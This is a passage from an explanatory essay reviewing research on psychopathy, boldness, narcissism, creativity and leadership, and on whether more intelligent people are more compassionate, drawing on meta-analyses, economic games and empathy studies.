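Exaggerated self-reports could produce this pattern. The same person fills in the personality questionnaire and the creativity questionnaire, so anyone who exaggerates will score too high on both. A typical boldness item is "I'm a born leader", and people who overrate themselves will agree with it. Suppose that boldness has nothing to do with real achievement, that exaggeration accounts for a tenth of the variation in reported achievement, and that exaggeration correlates at .4 with boldness. Boldness and reported achievement would then correlate at .4 × √.10, or about .13, which is as large as the correlation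 in Galang's pooled data.

This explanation fits narcissism better than psychopathy. People high in psychopathy reported more creative activities and achievements, but they did not rate themselves as more creative. Some may have lied about their achievements. Others may really have done more, because impulsive people who like excitement try more things and are less shy about showing their work in public. Telling these apart would take independent records of their work, such as exhibitions or patents.

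The performance results also count against the opposite view, that psychopathy makes people uncreative. *Personality Traits as Predictors of Malevolent Creative Ideation in Offenders* describes psychopaths as unlikely to engage in the imaginative thinking that creativity needs. If that were generally true, people with more psychopathic traits should do worse on creative tasks, but in the pooled studies they did about as well as other people.

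Narcissists' opinions of themselves look especially unreliable when compared with other people's judgments. Jonason (2017), in *The Dark Triad traits and individual differences in self-reported and other-rated creativity*, asked 402 people to think up unusual uses for things in three tasks. Four judges independently scored the ideas for number, creativity and harmfulness. Narcissistic people said they were more creative than most, but the judges rated their ideas as less creative.

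### Ideas for doing harm

Jonason's judges also found that people high in Machiavellianism or psychopathy proposed more harmful uses for innocent objects, though for psychopathy only among men. Psychologists call original thinking that aims at harm malevolent creativity. *A network meta-analysis of factors influencing malevolent creativity* ranks the dark triad among its main causes, along with aggression, hostility and moral disengagement, the habit of excusing one's own bad conduct. Empathy reduced it. The ranking reflects how likely each factor is to be among the most important, so a high rank does not mean a large effect.

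These findings are about how people use their creativity. When listing uses for a brick, someone who thinks only of doorstops and paperweights will miss any that involve hitting somebody. A callous person may not screen those uses out, so they may look inventive on tasks where harmful answers count, but this would not help them design a bridge.

A meta-analysis of 36 studies by Martin Storme, Pinar Celik and Nils Myszkowski, reported by PsyPost, offers some evidence that more creative people tend to behave a little less ethically. Unethical behaviour is a loose guide to concern for others, though, because plenty of people who cheat on their expenses love their friends and would help a stranger.

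### Successful psychopathy

Psychologists use the term "successful psychopathy" for people with psychopathic traits who stay out of serious trouble or even benefit from those traits, but they disagree about what makes such people different. *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale* (2025), which presents a new questionnaire for identifying such people, describes existing theories as inconsistent and competing.

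*Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness*, a study of leaders and their subordinates, distinguishes three models of successful psychopathy. In the differential-severity model, successful psychopaths have the same traits as criminal ones in a milder form. In the moderated-expression model, the traits are just as strong, but something else, such as intelligence or a good upbringing, keeps them in check. In the differential-configuration model, successful psychopaths have a different mix of traits, perhaps with more boldness and less impulsiveness.

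If the moderated-expression model is right, some successful people care about others as little as the worst offenders do and are clever enough to hide it. If the differential-configuration model is right, many "successful psychopaths" may instead be confident people with a fairly ordinary amount of concern.

In *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021) pooled the studies that counted psychopaths outside prisons and put the rate at 12.9 percent in organisations and 1.9 percent in community samples. The first figure comes from three samples totalling 668 people, with a confidence interval of 3.2 to 24.7 percent. Headlines have claimed that one in five chief executives is a psychopath, but none of the three samples consisted of chief executives. One was made up of purchasing and supply professionals, and another of an advertising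 agency's staff, nearly half of them in low-level jobs.

The three studies also defined psychopathy differently. The study of purchasing professionals counted anyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average on a questionnaire, which about 7 percent of the general population would do if scores followed a bell curve. Sanz-García and colleagues found a rate of 1.2 percent in the general population using the stricter Psychopathy Checklist and its variants. The choice of test could explain much of the gap between office workers and the general population.

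Sanz-García and colleagues also describe an online survey of 5,400 people by the psychologist Kevin Dutton, who ranked British professions by psychopathic traits. Chief executives and lawyers came near the top, but so did priests, chefs and civil servants. Surgeons were in the top ten and other physicians in the bottom ten. Creative artists were also in the bottom ten, which does not fit the idea that psychopathic traits are associated with creative work.

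Landay, Harms and Credé (2019), in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, combined 92 samples and found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective in the role. They were clearly worse at transformational leadership, which relies on inspiring and developing staff. In Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), Credé says there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

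The results differed by sex. Men with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly more effective. Women with the same tendencies were no more likely to become leaders and were rated less effective. Harms regards this as a double standard. It also means that the ratings partly reflect what people will tolerate from a man, so they are an imperfect guide to how well callous leaders do their jobs.

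*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014) is the most useful study for separating boldness from coldness. It surveyed 3,388 people using a short form of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory, which scores fearless dominance (close to boldness) separately from coldheartedness (a lack of empathy, guilt, love and loyalty). The table shows how much higher people in certain jobs scored than everyone else, in standard deviations.

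| Trait | Has held a management role | Works in a physically risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Self-centred impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Coldheartedness | 0.05 | 0.47 |

The average manager in this survey was bolder than about 64 percent of people who had never managed anyone, but colder than only 52 percent of them, which is close to no difference. Coldheartedness was also unrelated to income (−.01), so it seems to have done little to help or hinder people's careers.

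Coldheartedness was associated with physically risky work, but the 87 people in that group included police officers, firefighters and emergency medical staff, whose jobs are largely about helping others. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people in such jobs scored higher on coldheartedness than prisoners. The study's proposed explanation was that an ability to keep an emotional distance from people in distress may draw some people to the work. If so, a paramedic who stays calm beside a screaming patient could score as cold on a questionnaire while caring a great deal whether the patient lives.

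The survey has serious limits. Its participants had followed a link at the end of a magazine article, "Wisdom from Psychopaths", and their average psychopathy score was about one standard deviation above the norm. Leading a group project counted as management experience, so nearly two-thirds of participants qualified. The survey also cannot show whether bold people seek out leadership or leading makes people bolder.

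Lilienfeld and colleagues describe a study of 203 corporate employees in which those with higher scores on the Psychopathy Checklist were rated better for communication and creativity but worse for management skill and teamwork. Charm may explain the better ratings, since a fluent speaker can make ordinary ideas sound original. In another study, biographers rated the personalities of 42 American presidents, and those with higher estimated fearless dominance had done better at leadership, communication and handling crises. Anne Brice, writing for the University of California, Berkeley, notes that Theodore Roosevelt ranked first for fearless dominance. This finding is about boldness and does not suggest that Roosevelt was indifferent to other people.

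### Whether boldness is part of psychopathy

Boldness accounts for most of the favorable findings about psychopathy, so it matters whether boldness is part of psychopathy. The psychologists Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam pooled research on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and concluded that its fearless dominance scale was a poor measure of the disorder. Scott Lilienfeld, Christopher Patrick and colleagues (2012) replied that this conclusion is sharply at odds with the evidence on well-validated measures of psychopathy.

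Fuller, Gatner and Douglas (2022) review the evidence on boldness in *Concurrent, Convergent, and Discriminant Validity of the DSM-5 Section III Psychopathy Specifier*. Critics point out that boldness has little or no connection to crime and violence, and that bold people tend to be happier and have higher self-esteem. A personality disorder is supposed to impair the person who has it or harm others, and boldness seems to do neither. In several studies, boldness also correlated only weakly with other measures of psychopathy, with correlations sometimes as low as .06.

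Defenders reply that Cleckley's original patients were strikingly free of anxiety. They also cite a meta-analysis that found correlations of .39 to .44 between boldness and psychopathy measures not based on Hare's checklist. In Knowable Magazine's *The psychopathic path to success*, Patrick argues that boldness is harmless in itself but matters in combination with the other traits, because confidence makes it easier for a mean and impulsive person to charm people and use them.

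The data do not clearly support either side. Knowable Magazine describes a study of more than 1,000 students in which meanness and disinhibition accounted for antisocial behaviour and boldness added almost nothing. In *Investigating the Validity Evidence of the Swedish TriPM in High Security Prisoners*, bolder prisoners had higher total scores on the Psychopathy Checklist, but after adjustment for meanness and disinhibition, boldness was linked to antisocial behaviour and not to the affective traits.

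The 21-item Psychopathic Boldness Scale, a new questionnaire that aims to capture boldness as psychopaths show it, was one attempt to settle the argument. According to *From Controversy to Confusion*, a commentary on the scale, its correlations with other traits look more like those of meanness than those of boldness. The attempt to make boldness more psychopathic seems to have added meanness to it.

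We can learn little about missing concern for others from findings about boldness, whether or not boldness is part of psychopathy. If it isn't, the research on leadership and creativity is mostly about confident people, and if it is, the research is about a part of psychopathy that involves no particular attitude to anyone's welfare.

To learn whether callousness itself helps people succeed, researchers need to compare people who are equally bold but differ in callousness. The correlations in Lilienfeld and colleagues' 2014 survey allow a rough comparison of this kind. The number of leadership positions people had held correlated at .15 with fearless dominance and .05 with coldheartedness, but the two traits correlated at .53 with each other. Holding fearless dominance constant changes the correlation for coldheartedness from .05 to about −.04. The small advantage that cold people seemed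 to have in becoming leaders therefore came from their boldness.

Silverio and colleagues cite several studies in which primary psychopathy, the callous and unemotional kind, was associated with greater success in life, and others that found no association. Questionnaires for primary psychopathy usually measure manipulation and self-interest as well as coldness, so any link with success could come from a strong wish to get ahead rather than from coldness.

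### What a single case can prove

One person is enough to show that high ability and a lack of concern for others can coexist, if there is good evidence of both. Ability can be documented with a test score or with work that nobody could fake, but a lack of concern is much harder to document. Knowable Magazine recounts Cleckley's description of a businessman who worked hard and seemed normal apart from bouts of infidelity, callousness, wild drinking and risk-taking. The description shows that he sometimes treated people badly, but not whether he cared about nobody or cared and gave in to impulses he later regretted.

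A convincing case would need accounts from many people over many years, including accounts of how the person acted when kindness went against their interests and nobody important was watching. It would also need to show how they treated the people closest to them. An executive who ruins suppliers without a second thought but sits up all night with a sick daughter has concern, though it is narrow. Her case would show only that high ability does not make concern extend to strangers.

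If the evidence is good enough, one case refutes the claim that everyone above some level of intelligence cares about others. This is true however rare such a person is, and whether or not they meet any definition of psychopathy.

Case histories are almost no help in estimating how common highly intelligent people without concern for others are. A large country probably has thousands of highly psychopathic people with IQs above 130. Biographers could write many accurate books about them, even though highly psychopathic people are less likely than others to be that intelligent. Writers also choose the most striking lives. Few people would buy a biography of a callous man of average ability who kept losing jobs, or of a gifted engineer who was nice to everyone.

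A single life also can't show cause and effect. A ruthless and successful businessman may have succeeded because of his ruthlessness, or despite it, with the help of talent, family money or luck. Finding out would require knowing how he would have done if he had cared about other people, and his biography can't show that.

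## Whether more intelligent people are more caring

Highly psychopathic people make up about 1 percent of the population, so their test scores are weak evidence about the other 99 percent. Most people care about others, but some care far more than others. Most of the evidence on whether caring rises or falls with intelligence comes from personality questionnaires. Psychologists have also used tests of how well people read emotions, and economists have watched people play games for money.

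### Agreeableness and compassion

Personality researchers usually describe people by the Big Five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness. Agreeableness is the tendency to get along with others. Many researchers divide it into compassion, which covers sympathy and a willingness to help, and politeness, which covers following the rules of considerate behavior. Compassion is closer to empathic concern, because a person can be polite without caring about others' welfare.

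Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, pooled 375 samples with 329,621 people and found a correlation of −.01 between general mental ability and agreeableness. Compassion, however, correlated with general mental ability at .21 across 17 samples with 357,568 people, or .26 after correction for random error in the tests. The correlations for politeness, cooperativeness and freedom from aggression were all .00, and the correlation for modesty was −.10.

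A correlation of .21 would be large enough to matter in practice under the guideline that Stanek and Ones adopt in their book *Of Anchors & Sails*, which treats .20 as a medium effect. At that correlation, someone with an IQ of 130 would be predicted to score higher on compassion than about 66 percent of people.

However, 99 percent of the people behind the .21 figure came from Project Talent, a survey of American high school students that began in 1960. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones repeated their analysis without it. The table shows the uncorrected correlations for compassion. Induction is the ability to work out a rule from examples, and fluid ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Project Talent did not contribute to the fluid ability result.

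| Ability | Correlation with compassion, all samples | People | Correlation without Project Talent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mental ability | +.21 | 357,568 | −.01 | 3,021 |
| Induction | +.10 | 385,883 | −.04 | 25,481 |
| Fluid ability | −.05 | 41,967 | −.05 | 41,967 |

Without Project Talent, a very large survey, the link between intelligence and compassion disappears or turns slightly negative. So the answer depends on whether that survey is better evidence than several dozen small ones.

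### What the high school students were asked

Project Talent's strengths are its large sample and wide range of ability. Pozzebon, Damian and colleagues (2013), in *Establishing the validity and reliability of the Project Talent Personality Inventory*, describe a sample of more than 440,000 students, about 5 percent of the US high school population, from 1,353 schools. Many smaller studies recruit university students or job applicants, who differ less in ability than teenagers do, which makes correlations with ability harder to detect.

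The measure of compassion is weaker. Of the inventory's ten scales, the closest to compassion is Social Sensitivity, which Pozzebon and colleagues describe as the propensity to put oneself in another's place. A typical item is "I don't like to see someone's feelings hurt". The scale therefore mixes cognitive empathy, or taking another person's perspective, with concern for what happens to them. It also relies entirely on teenagers' own reports about themselves.

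Brighter students in Project Talent also described themselves more favourably in many other ways. The correlations within the survey can be roughly estimated from those that Stanek and Ones report with and without it. General mental ability correlated at about .21 with compassion, .28 with industriousness, .26 with having an even temper and .22 with self-esteem. In the other samples, the correlations were .10 for industriousness, .07 for even temper and .12 for self-esteem. Intelligence may therefore have been associated with a good opinion of oneself, or with presenting oneself well on a questionnaire, more than with compassion in particular.

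Careless answers could have the same effect. The original scoring gave a student one point for each item that described them "quite well" or "extremely well", and was reversed for negative items. A student who ticked at random among the five options would earn a point on 40 percent of the items. Most people claim more sympathy than that. When Pozzebon and colleagues gave the inventory to 3,934 adults in 2011, the average answer on Social Sensitivity was 3.89 out of 5, close to "quite well". Students who read poorly or lost interest partway through the 150 items would tend to get low compassion scores as well as low test scores, however kind they were.

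The .21 correlation could still mean that brighter teenagers in 1960 really were a little more considerate, perhaps because they matured earlier. But it comes from one inventory, in which intelligence correlated equally strongly with hard work and good temper, so it is weak evidence that intelligence makes people more compassionate.

### A second meta-analysis

Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, used only four modern families of questionnaire and analysed each component separately. This was stricter than the approach of Stanek and Ones, who sorted hundreds of scales from many questionnaires into categories and so risked treating different traits as one. Anglim and colleagues found a correlation of .00 between agreeableness and intelligence across 196 samples with 109,984 people. The components closest to concern for others gave these results:

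| Component | Correlation with intelligence | 95% confidence interval | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (NEO questionnaire) | −.07 | −.09 to −.04 | 28,635 |
| Tender-mindedness (NEO) | −.05 | −.08 to −.03 | 28,635 |
| Compassion (Big Five Aspect Scales) | +.10 | .03 to .18 | 3,044 |
| Compassion (Big Five Inventory-2) | +.01 | −.09 to .11 | 1,477 |

The largest of these effects would barely show in everyday life. With a correlation of −.07, someone with an IQ of 130 would have a predicted altruism score at about the 44th percentile, and with +.10 a predicted compassion score at about the 58th. The correlation is positive on some questionnaires and negative on others, as one would expect if the true correlation were close to zero and the wording of the items shifted it slightly. Anglim and colleagues also found little sign of a curved relationship, so there is no good reason to think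 that a link appears only at high ability.

Individual studies differ on whether the relationship is positive or negative. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to the Big Five personality trait "agreeableness"?*, measured trust, compassion and empathy in 493 people and concluded that IQ and agreeableness are "barely" related. They found a slight positive correlation between IQ and some of the three. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* reports a negative correlation (−.24) between cognitive ability and a factor labelled agreeableness. But that factor also included low hostility and low paranoia, so it is not a clean measure of caring.

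In *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones propose a theory of why compassion should rise with ability while politeness falls. They suggest that compassion takes energy but earns social credit, which benefits the person later. Politeness requires people to hold back rude or manipulative behaviour, and able people may have less need of it. The correlation between compassion and ability that the theory explains depends on Project Talent. The theory also describes compassion in terms of its benefits to the compassionate person, but people can benefit from being kind without that being their motive.

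These results are loosely consistent with psychopathy research, in which more callous people had slightly lower test scores. In the general population, intelligence is at most a very weak predictor of how caring people say they are.

### Reading emotions is a different skill

Intelligent people tend to be better at working out what others feel. In a typical test of emotion recognition, participants see photographs or short recordings of people expressing emotions and pick a label for each, such as fear or disgust. Answers are marked right or wrong, so people can't raise their scores by overrating their own ability. Schlegel, Palese and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Emotion Recognition Ability and Intelligence*, pooled 471 results from 133 samples and found an average correlation of .19 between the two abilities after allowing for publication bias, the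 tendency of journals to favor positive findings.

The correlation between intelligence and emotion recognition is modest, but much better supported than any between intelligence and compassion. Intelligence accounts for nearly 4 percent of the variation in emotion recognition. Part of the correlation may arise because the tests also require people to follow instructions, know what the emotion words mean and concentrate.

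People can use skill in understanding others for any purpose. Blain, Kent and colleagues (2025), in *Constructs across a hierarchical, dimensional model of psychopathology*, studied 653 adults in two groups. The first group was 337 people from around Minneapolis and St. Paul. The second was 164 patients with a history of psychosis, 99 of their close relatives and 53 healthy volunteers. Participants filled in questionnaires about troublesome personality traits and took ordinary ability tests and tests of social understanding. For the social tests, the first group read short stories and answered questions about what the characters were thinking, and the second did tasks such as identifying emotions in faces and voices.

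People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, which here meant dishonesty and manipulativeness, did better on both the ability tests and the social tests, which measured how well they read others. People who scored higher on detachment, or withdrawal from other people, did worse on the social tests even after Blain and colleagues allowed for general ability.

The Machiavellianism score that Blain and colleagues linked to higher intelligence is the manipulativeness left over after they separated out a general factor, which captures how troubled a person is across all the questionnaires. A high score therefore describes people who manipulate others but have relatively few other problems. Ordinary questionnaire scores show no such link. Stanek and Ones found a correlation of .01 between Machiavellianism and general mental ability in 17 samples. Manipulative people are probably no more intelligent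 than others on average, though those with few other problems may be.

### Cooperation between people who will meet again

Economists use the prisoner's dilemma to study how people treat each other when money is at stake, which questionnaires and emotion tests do not show. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used the following payoffs in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. Each cell gives your points first and the other player's second.

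| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48, 48 | 12, 50 |
| You defect | 50, 12 | 25, 25 |

If the game is played once, a player earns more points by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 50 points instead of 48 if the other player cooperates, and 25 instead of 12 if the other player defects. But both players earn more if they both cooperate (48 points each) than if they both defect (25 each).

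When the game is repeated, cooperating can be the better choice even for a player who cares only about their own earnings. Suppose that after every round there is a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner, so that on average three more rounds follow the first. Suppose also that your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for the rest of the game. If you defect in the first round, you gain 2 points immediately but lose 23 points (48 minus 25) in each later round, or 69 points on average. Cooperating therefore leaves you 67 points better off on average.

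If the partner always defects, a player who cooperates in the first round loses 13 points (25 minus 12). If the partner reciprocates, the player gains 67. A selfish player should therefore start by cooperating if there is more than about a 16 percent chance that the partner will reciprocate. If the chance of another round is only 50 percent, just one more round follows on average, so the gain falls to 21 points and the partner must be at least 38 percent likely to reciprocate.

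Proto and colleagues gave participants an intelligence test made up of visual patterns to complete, then split them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. Each group played many repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, changing partners between games. They describe the early results in a 2014 working paper, *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The two groups cooperated about equally often at first. Cooperation then rose in the higher-scoring group until nearly everyone cooperated, while it declined in the lower-scoring group.

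The difference built up from small lapses. After a round in which the partner had cooperated, lower-scoring players were somewhat more likely to defect and take the extra 2 points. Their partners responded, and cooperation broke down. Higher-scoring players were better at seeing that taking 2 points now would lose them far more later, or at acting on this consistently.

The higher-scoring players did not cooperate more in the first game, before anyone had learned how the others played. When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round, which left less to gain from cooperating, the two groups no longer differed. If the higher-scoring players had simply been kinder, they should have cooperated more in both cases. According to the 2019 article, intelligence mattered most in games where a short-term gain led to a long-term loss. Agreeableness, the trait that has more to do with caring,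 also increased cooperation, but the effect wore off.

The experiment is good evidence that intelligence helps people sustain profitable cooperation. It reveals little about their motives, because a selfish player and a caring one would often make the same choices in this game. The results also describe groups rather than individuals. Higher-scoring players were grouped together and learned that cooperation was safe, but the same people might have learned to defect among lower-scoring players.

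### Giving money to a stranger

The dictator game removes the strategic reasons for being nice. The experimenter gives one person money and lets them share any of it with a stranger, who cannot reward or punish them. A selfish player keeps everything, however far ahead they think. If more intelligent people care more about others, they should give more.

The results are mixed. *Too Smart to Be Selfish?* (Chen, Chiu and colleagues, 2013) compared American students' generosity with their academic records. In the dictator game, where one person decides how much money to share with another, students with higher scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, the college admissions test, gave more, but those with higher grade averages gave less. In a second task, a series of small decisions about dividing money, students with higher test scores and those with higher grades were both more generous.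 Grades depend on effort and ambition as well as ability, which may be why the results for grades and test scores differed in the dictator game. The link between ability and generosity therefore depended on both the measure of ability and the task.

Some of the conflict may come from how much giving costs. For example, you might have to choose between 10 dollars each for you and another person, or 10 for you and 18 for them. The second option helps them at no cost to you, but leaves you with less than they get. In *The Cognitive Basis of Social Behavior*, Corgnet, Espín and Hernán-González (2015) had people decide how to divide money and take the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. People who did well on the puzzles were more likely to help when it cost them little or nothing. People who did badly were more likely to insist on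 equal shares or choose options that left the other person worse off. When helping was expensive, people who did well were, if anything, less generous, but only in one of the two studies.

Someone who dislikes falling behind may turn down the 18 dollars for the other person on impulse, but may realize after stopping to think that they lose nothing by allowing it. This reflection removes a reason for not helping, though it does not seem to make people willing to give up more of their own money. Corgnet and colleagues also found that general intelligence did not explain the link, so their result is about a habit of checking first impressions.

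Dictator games have their own limits, because the sums are small and participants know that researchers will see their choices. More intelligent participants may also be more likely to guess that the study is about generosity.

### Income and education

Studies of behaviour outside the laboratory are also hard to interpret because intelligent people tend to stay in education longer and earn more, and people with more money can give more away. Suppose that intelligence correlates at .2 with income and that income correlates at .3 with donations. If intelligence had no other connection with giving, it would still correlate with donations at .2 × .3, or .06, which is as large as most of the correlations between intelligence and caring in the questionnaire studies. Education could add to this in the same way.

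The result also depends on how giving is measured. A household that earns 200,000 dollars and donates 3,000 gives three times as much as one that earns 40,000 and donates 1,000, but it gives a smaller share of its income (1.5 percent against 2.5 percent). Neither figure measures concern well, because 1,000 dollars is a greater sacrifice for the poorer household and a well-off donor may also be giving to gain a good reputation.

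Adjusting for income and education may remove some of the effect of intelligence on concern for others. If a bright student goes to university, makes friends from other countries and comes to care about what happens there, her intelligence has contributed to her concern through her education. Comparing her only with people of the same education would hide that contribution. But without adjusting for education, researchers would attribute to intelligence the effects of anything that runs in well-educated families, such as parents who volunteer. Comparing siblings who differ in ability would partly solve this problem, because they share much of their upbringing.

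## Laboratory tests and brain scans of empathy in psychopathy

In the general population, intelligent people read emotions slightly better than others do but describe themselves as hardly more caring. This suggests that understanding people and caring about them are partly separate, and psychologists have long treated psychopathy as the extreme case of this separation. On the textbook view, psychopathic people know what others think and feel but feel nothing in response. *The anatomy of empathy*, an article on how people share one another's experiences, calls psychopathy "perhaps the archetypal empathy disorder".

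If the textbook view is right, cognitive empathy can be complete without producing any concern, and greater intelligence would not help a person who lacks that concern. People high in psychopathy should then do as well as anyone on tests of cognitive empathy but much worse on tests of affective empathy. Studies using stories, questionnaires, photographs and brain scans support a weaker version of this prediction, though some researchers doubt the weaker version too.

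### Boys who cared less and boys who understood less

*Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) compared 96 boys aged 9 to 16 in four groups. Teachers rated the boys' behaviour and callousness. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning serious conduct problems and high callousness. Another 23 had conduct problems without the callousness, 21 had autism, and 31 served as a comparison group.

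To measure caring, Jones and colleagues had the boys imagine hurting another boy in eight stories, either in retaliation or to get something they wanted. The boys rated from 1 to 4 how much they would care about the results, such as making the victim feel bad or being in charge. In a separate task, they reported how much fear, guilt or other emotion they would feel in everyday situations.

Two tasks measured theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking, which overlaps heavily with cognitive empathy. In one, a boy in a story hides some chocolate while a girl is out of the room, but she secretly sees him through the window. Participants had to say where the girl thinks the chocolate is and where the boy thinks she will look for it. In the other, they watched cartoons of two moving triangles, in which one might seem to be tricking the other, and described what was happening.

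When the violence in the story was a way of getting something, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less than the comparison boys about the victim's feelings and more about being the boss. The boys with autism answered questions about victims much as the comparison boys did. Boys who had conduct problems without callousness also did not differ from the comparison group, so bad behaviour alone does not explain the result. The table lists some of the other average scores.

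| Measure | Psychopathic tendencies | Conduct problems only | Autism | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own fear (1 to 4) | 2.28 | 2.54 | 3.09 | 2.90 |
| Own guilt (1 to 4) | 2.89 | 3.27 | 3.43 | 3.35 |
| Chocolate story (0 to 14) | 14.00 | 13.65 | 13.20 | 13.93 |
| Triangles: seeing intentions (0 to 20) | 12.26 | 13.16 | 11.19 | 13.75 |
| IQ | 87 | 91 | 94 | 100 |

Jones and colleagues concluded that boys with psychopathic tendencies have trouble responding to other people's distress, while boys with autism have trouble knowing what other people think. The evidence about caring is fairly good because two sources agree. Teachers had chosen the callous group, and the boys in it then said they cared less. But the boys were describing what they would feel in an imaginary fight, and some may have wanted to look tough.

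The evidence that the callous boys' understanding was intact is much weaker. They all got full marks on the chocolate story, but nearly everyone else did too, and the test was too easy to show small differences. On the triangles they scored about 1.5 points below the comparison boys, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The gap was not statistically significant in groups of this size, but it is not small, and their average was closer to that of the boys with autism than to that of the comparison boys. Their lower average IQ may account for some of the gap. A much larger study would be needed to tell whether their understanding is intact.

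### Studies pooled by the hundred

Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. They separated psychopathy from general antisocial behaviour, which many earlier studies had combined. The table shows how far each kind of group fell below its comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Group | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
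|---|---|---|
| People high in psychopathy | −0.22 | −0.40 |
| Antisocial people | −0.43 | −0.11 |

People high in psychopathy score lower than comparison groups on both affective and cognitive empathy. The gap is larger for affective empathy, in the direction textbooks describe, but neither kind of empathy is close to absent. A gap of 0.40 standard deviations in affective empathy puts the average person in the high-psychopathy group at about the 34th percentile of the comparison group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one high in psychopathy would have the higher affective empathy about 39 times out of 100.

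The results also differ by trait. Callous and unemotional traits had correlations of −.34 to −.46 with affective empathy and about −.26 with cognitive empathy. Boldness was unrelated to cognitive empathy (.03). Manipulative and grandiose traits were associated with lower cognitive empathy (−.16) and lower affective empathy (−.25). These figures do not support the popular idea that manipulators are especially good at reading people.

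Lower intelligence explains very little of the gap in cognitive empathy. Intelligence correlates at about .19 with recognising emotions and about −.075 with psychopathy. If intelligence were the only link between psychopathy and emotion recognition, the two would correlate at −.014, the product of those figures. The gap of 0.22 standard deviations corresponds to a correlation of about −.11, nearly eight times as large.

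In another meta-analysis, Burghart and Mier (2022) pooled studies that had used the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the most common empathy questionnaire, and a questionnaire measuring alexithymia, or difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. They found that people with more psychopathic traits reported less empathy and that the strength of the link varied by trait, according to *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023).

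People can misjudge or misreport their own empathy, so Song and colleagues looked only at studies that gave participants a task. They combined 142 results from 42 studies with 7,463 people, and found that those with more psychopathic traits did worse. The deficit appeared in adults and children, in prisons and in the community, and whether clinicians or participants rated the psychopathic traits. It remained when they kept only the tasks that met a strict definition, in which a person must think about someone else's mental state and keep it apart from their own.

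Song and colleagues also found that interpersonal and affective traits were associated with a larger deficit than impulsive and antisocial ones. This is hard to reconcile with the textbook view that understanding is intact on the cold and manipulative side of psychopathy. Callous people may be less interested in the characters in a test and put less effort into working out what they think. If so, their low scores partly reflect not caring, and a test of understanding cannot fully separate a lack of concern from a lack of understanding.

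### Eighty-nine percent null

Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?* They reviewed 66 studies, published between 1980 and 2023, that had measured psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist or one of its variants. The studies had 5,711 participants, most of them in forensic samples. Some participants took empathy tests, mostly questionnaires, and others tried to identify emotions from pictures or videos. Only 182 of the 1,672 results (10.89 percent) were statistically significant. The rest were null, meaning that the researchers found no reliable difference.

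Larsen and colleagues found little evidence that people with high checklist scores differ from others in their capacity for empathy. They argue that courts and prisons should stop inferring a lack of empathy from the checklist. If a clinician scoring the checklist rates a prisoner as callous and lacking empathy, but the prisoner then does as well as others on a good empathy test, either the clinician is wrong or the test misses what the clinician saw.

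But a null result does not show that there is no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. If empathy had nothing to do with psychopathy, about 84 of the 1,672 results should still have been significant by chance. Larsen and colleagues counted more than twice that many. The excess does not prove a real difference, because the average study supplied 25 results from the same people, and such results tend to be correlated.

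Studies with more participants are more likely to find a significant result when a real difference exists. The studies averaged 87 participants. The table shows how often a study of that size would find a significant result for different true correlations between psychopathy and empathy.

| True correlation | Share of results that would be significant | Expected number out of 1,672 |
|---|---|---|
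| 0 | 5% | 84 |
| −.08 | 11% | 190 |
| −.11 | 17% | 290 |
| −.20 | 46% | 760 |

The 182 significant results are about what we would expect if every test had a true correlation of −.08, which would explain less than 1 percent of the variation in empathy. The same number would also appear if, for example, 7 percent of the tests had a true correlation of −.35 and the rest had none, so a review that only counts significant results could miss a strong effect in one narrow area.

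Larsen and colleagues also compared studies by statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect if there is one. If a real difference exists, high-powered studies should find it more often, but only 10.7 percent of their results were significant, compared with 18.6 percent in low-powered studies. The likely reason is that small studies with striking results are easier to publish, or that researchers tried several analyses and reported the ones that gave significant results. A researcher who can test a total score, two factors and six emotions has many chances to find one. Some of the 182 significant results are therefore probably false positives, and the true average effect may be even closer to zero than −.08.

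### Why the reviews disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from counting results instead of averaging them. Suppose the true correlation is −.20 and ten studies test for it with 87 people each. On average, four or five of them would find a significant result, so a reviewer who counted would report that most findings were null. A reviewer who combined the data from all 870 people would detect the correlation almost every time.

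But low statistical power cannot explain all of the nonsignificant results. The gaps that Campos and colleagues found correspond to correlations of about −.11 for cognitive empathy and −.20 for affective empathy. If the effects in the checklist studies were that large, between 17 and 46 percent of their results should have been significant. Only 11 percent were, so either the effects in these studies are smaller or the pooled averages are too large.

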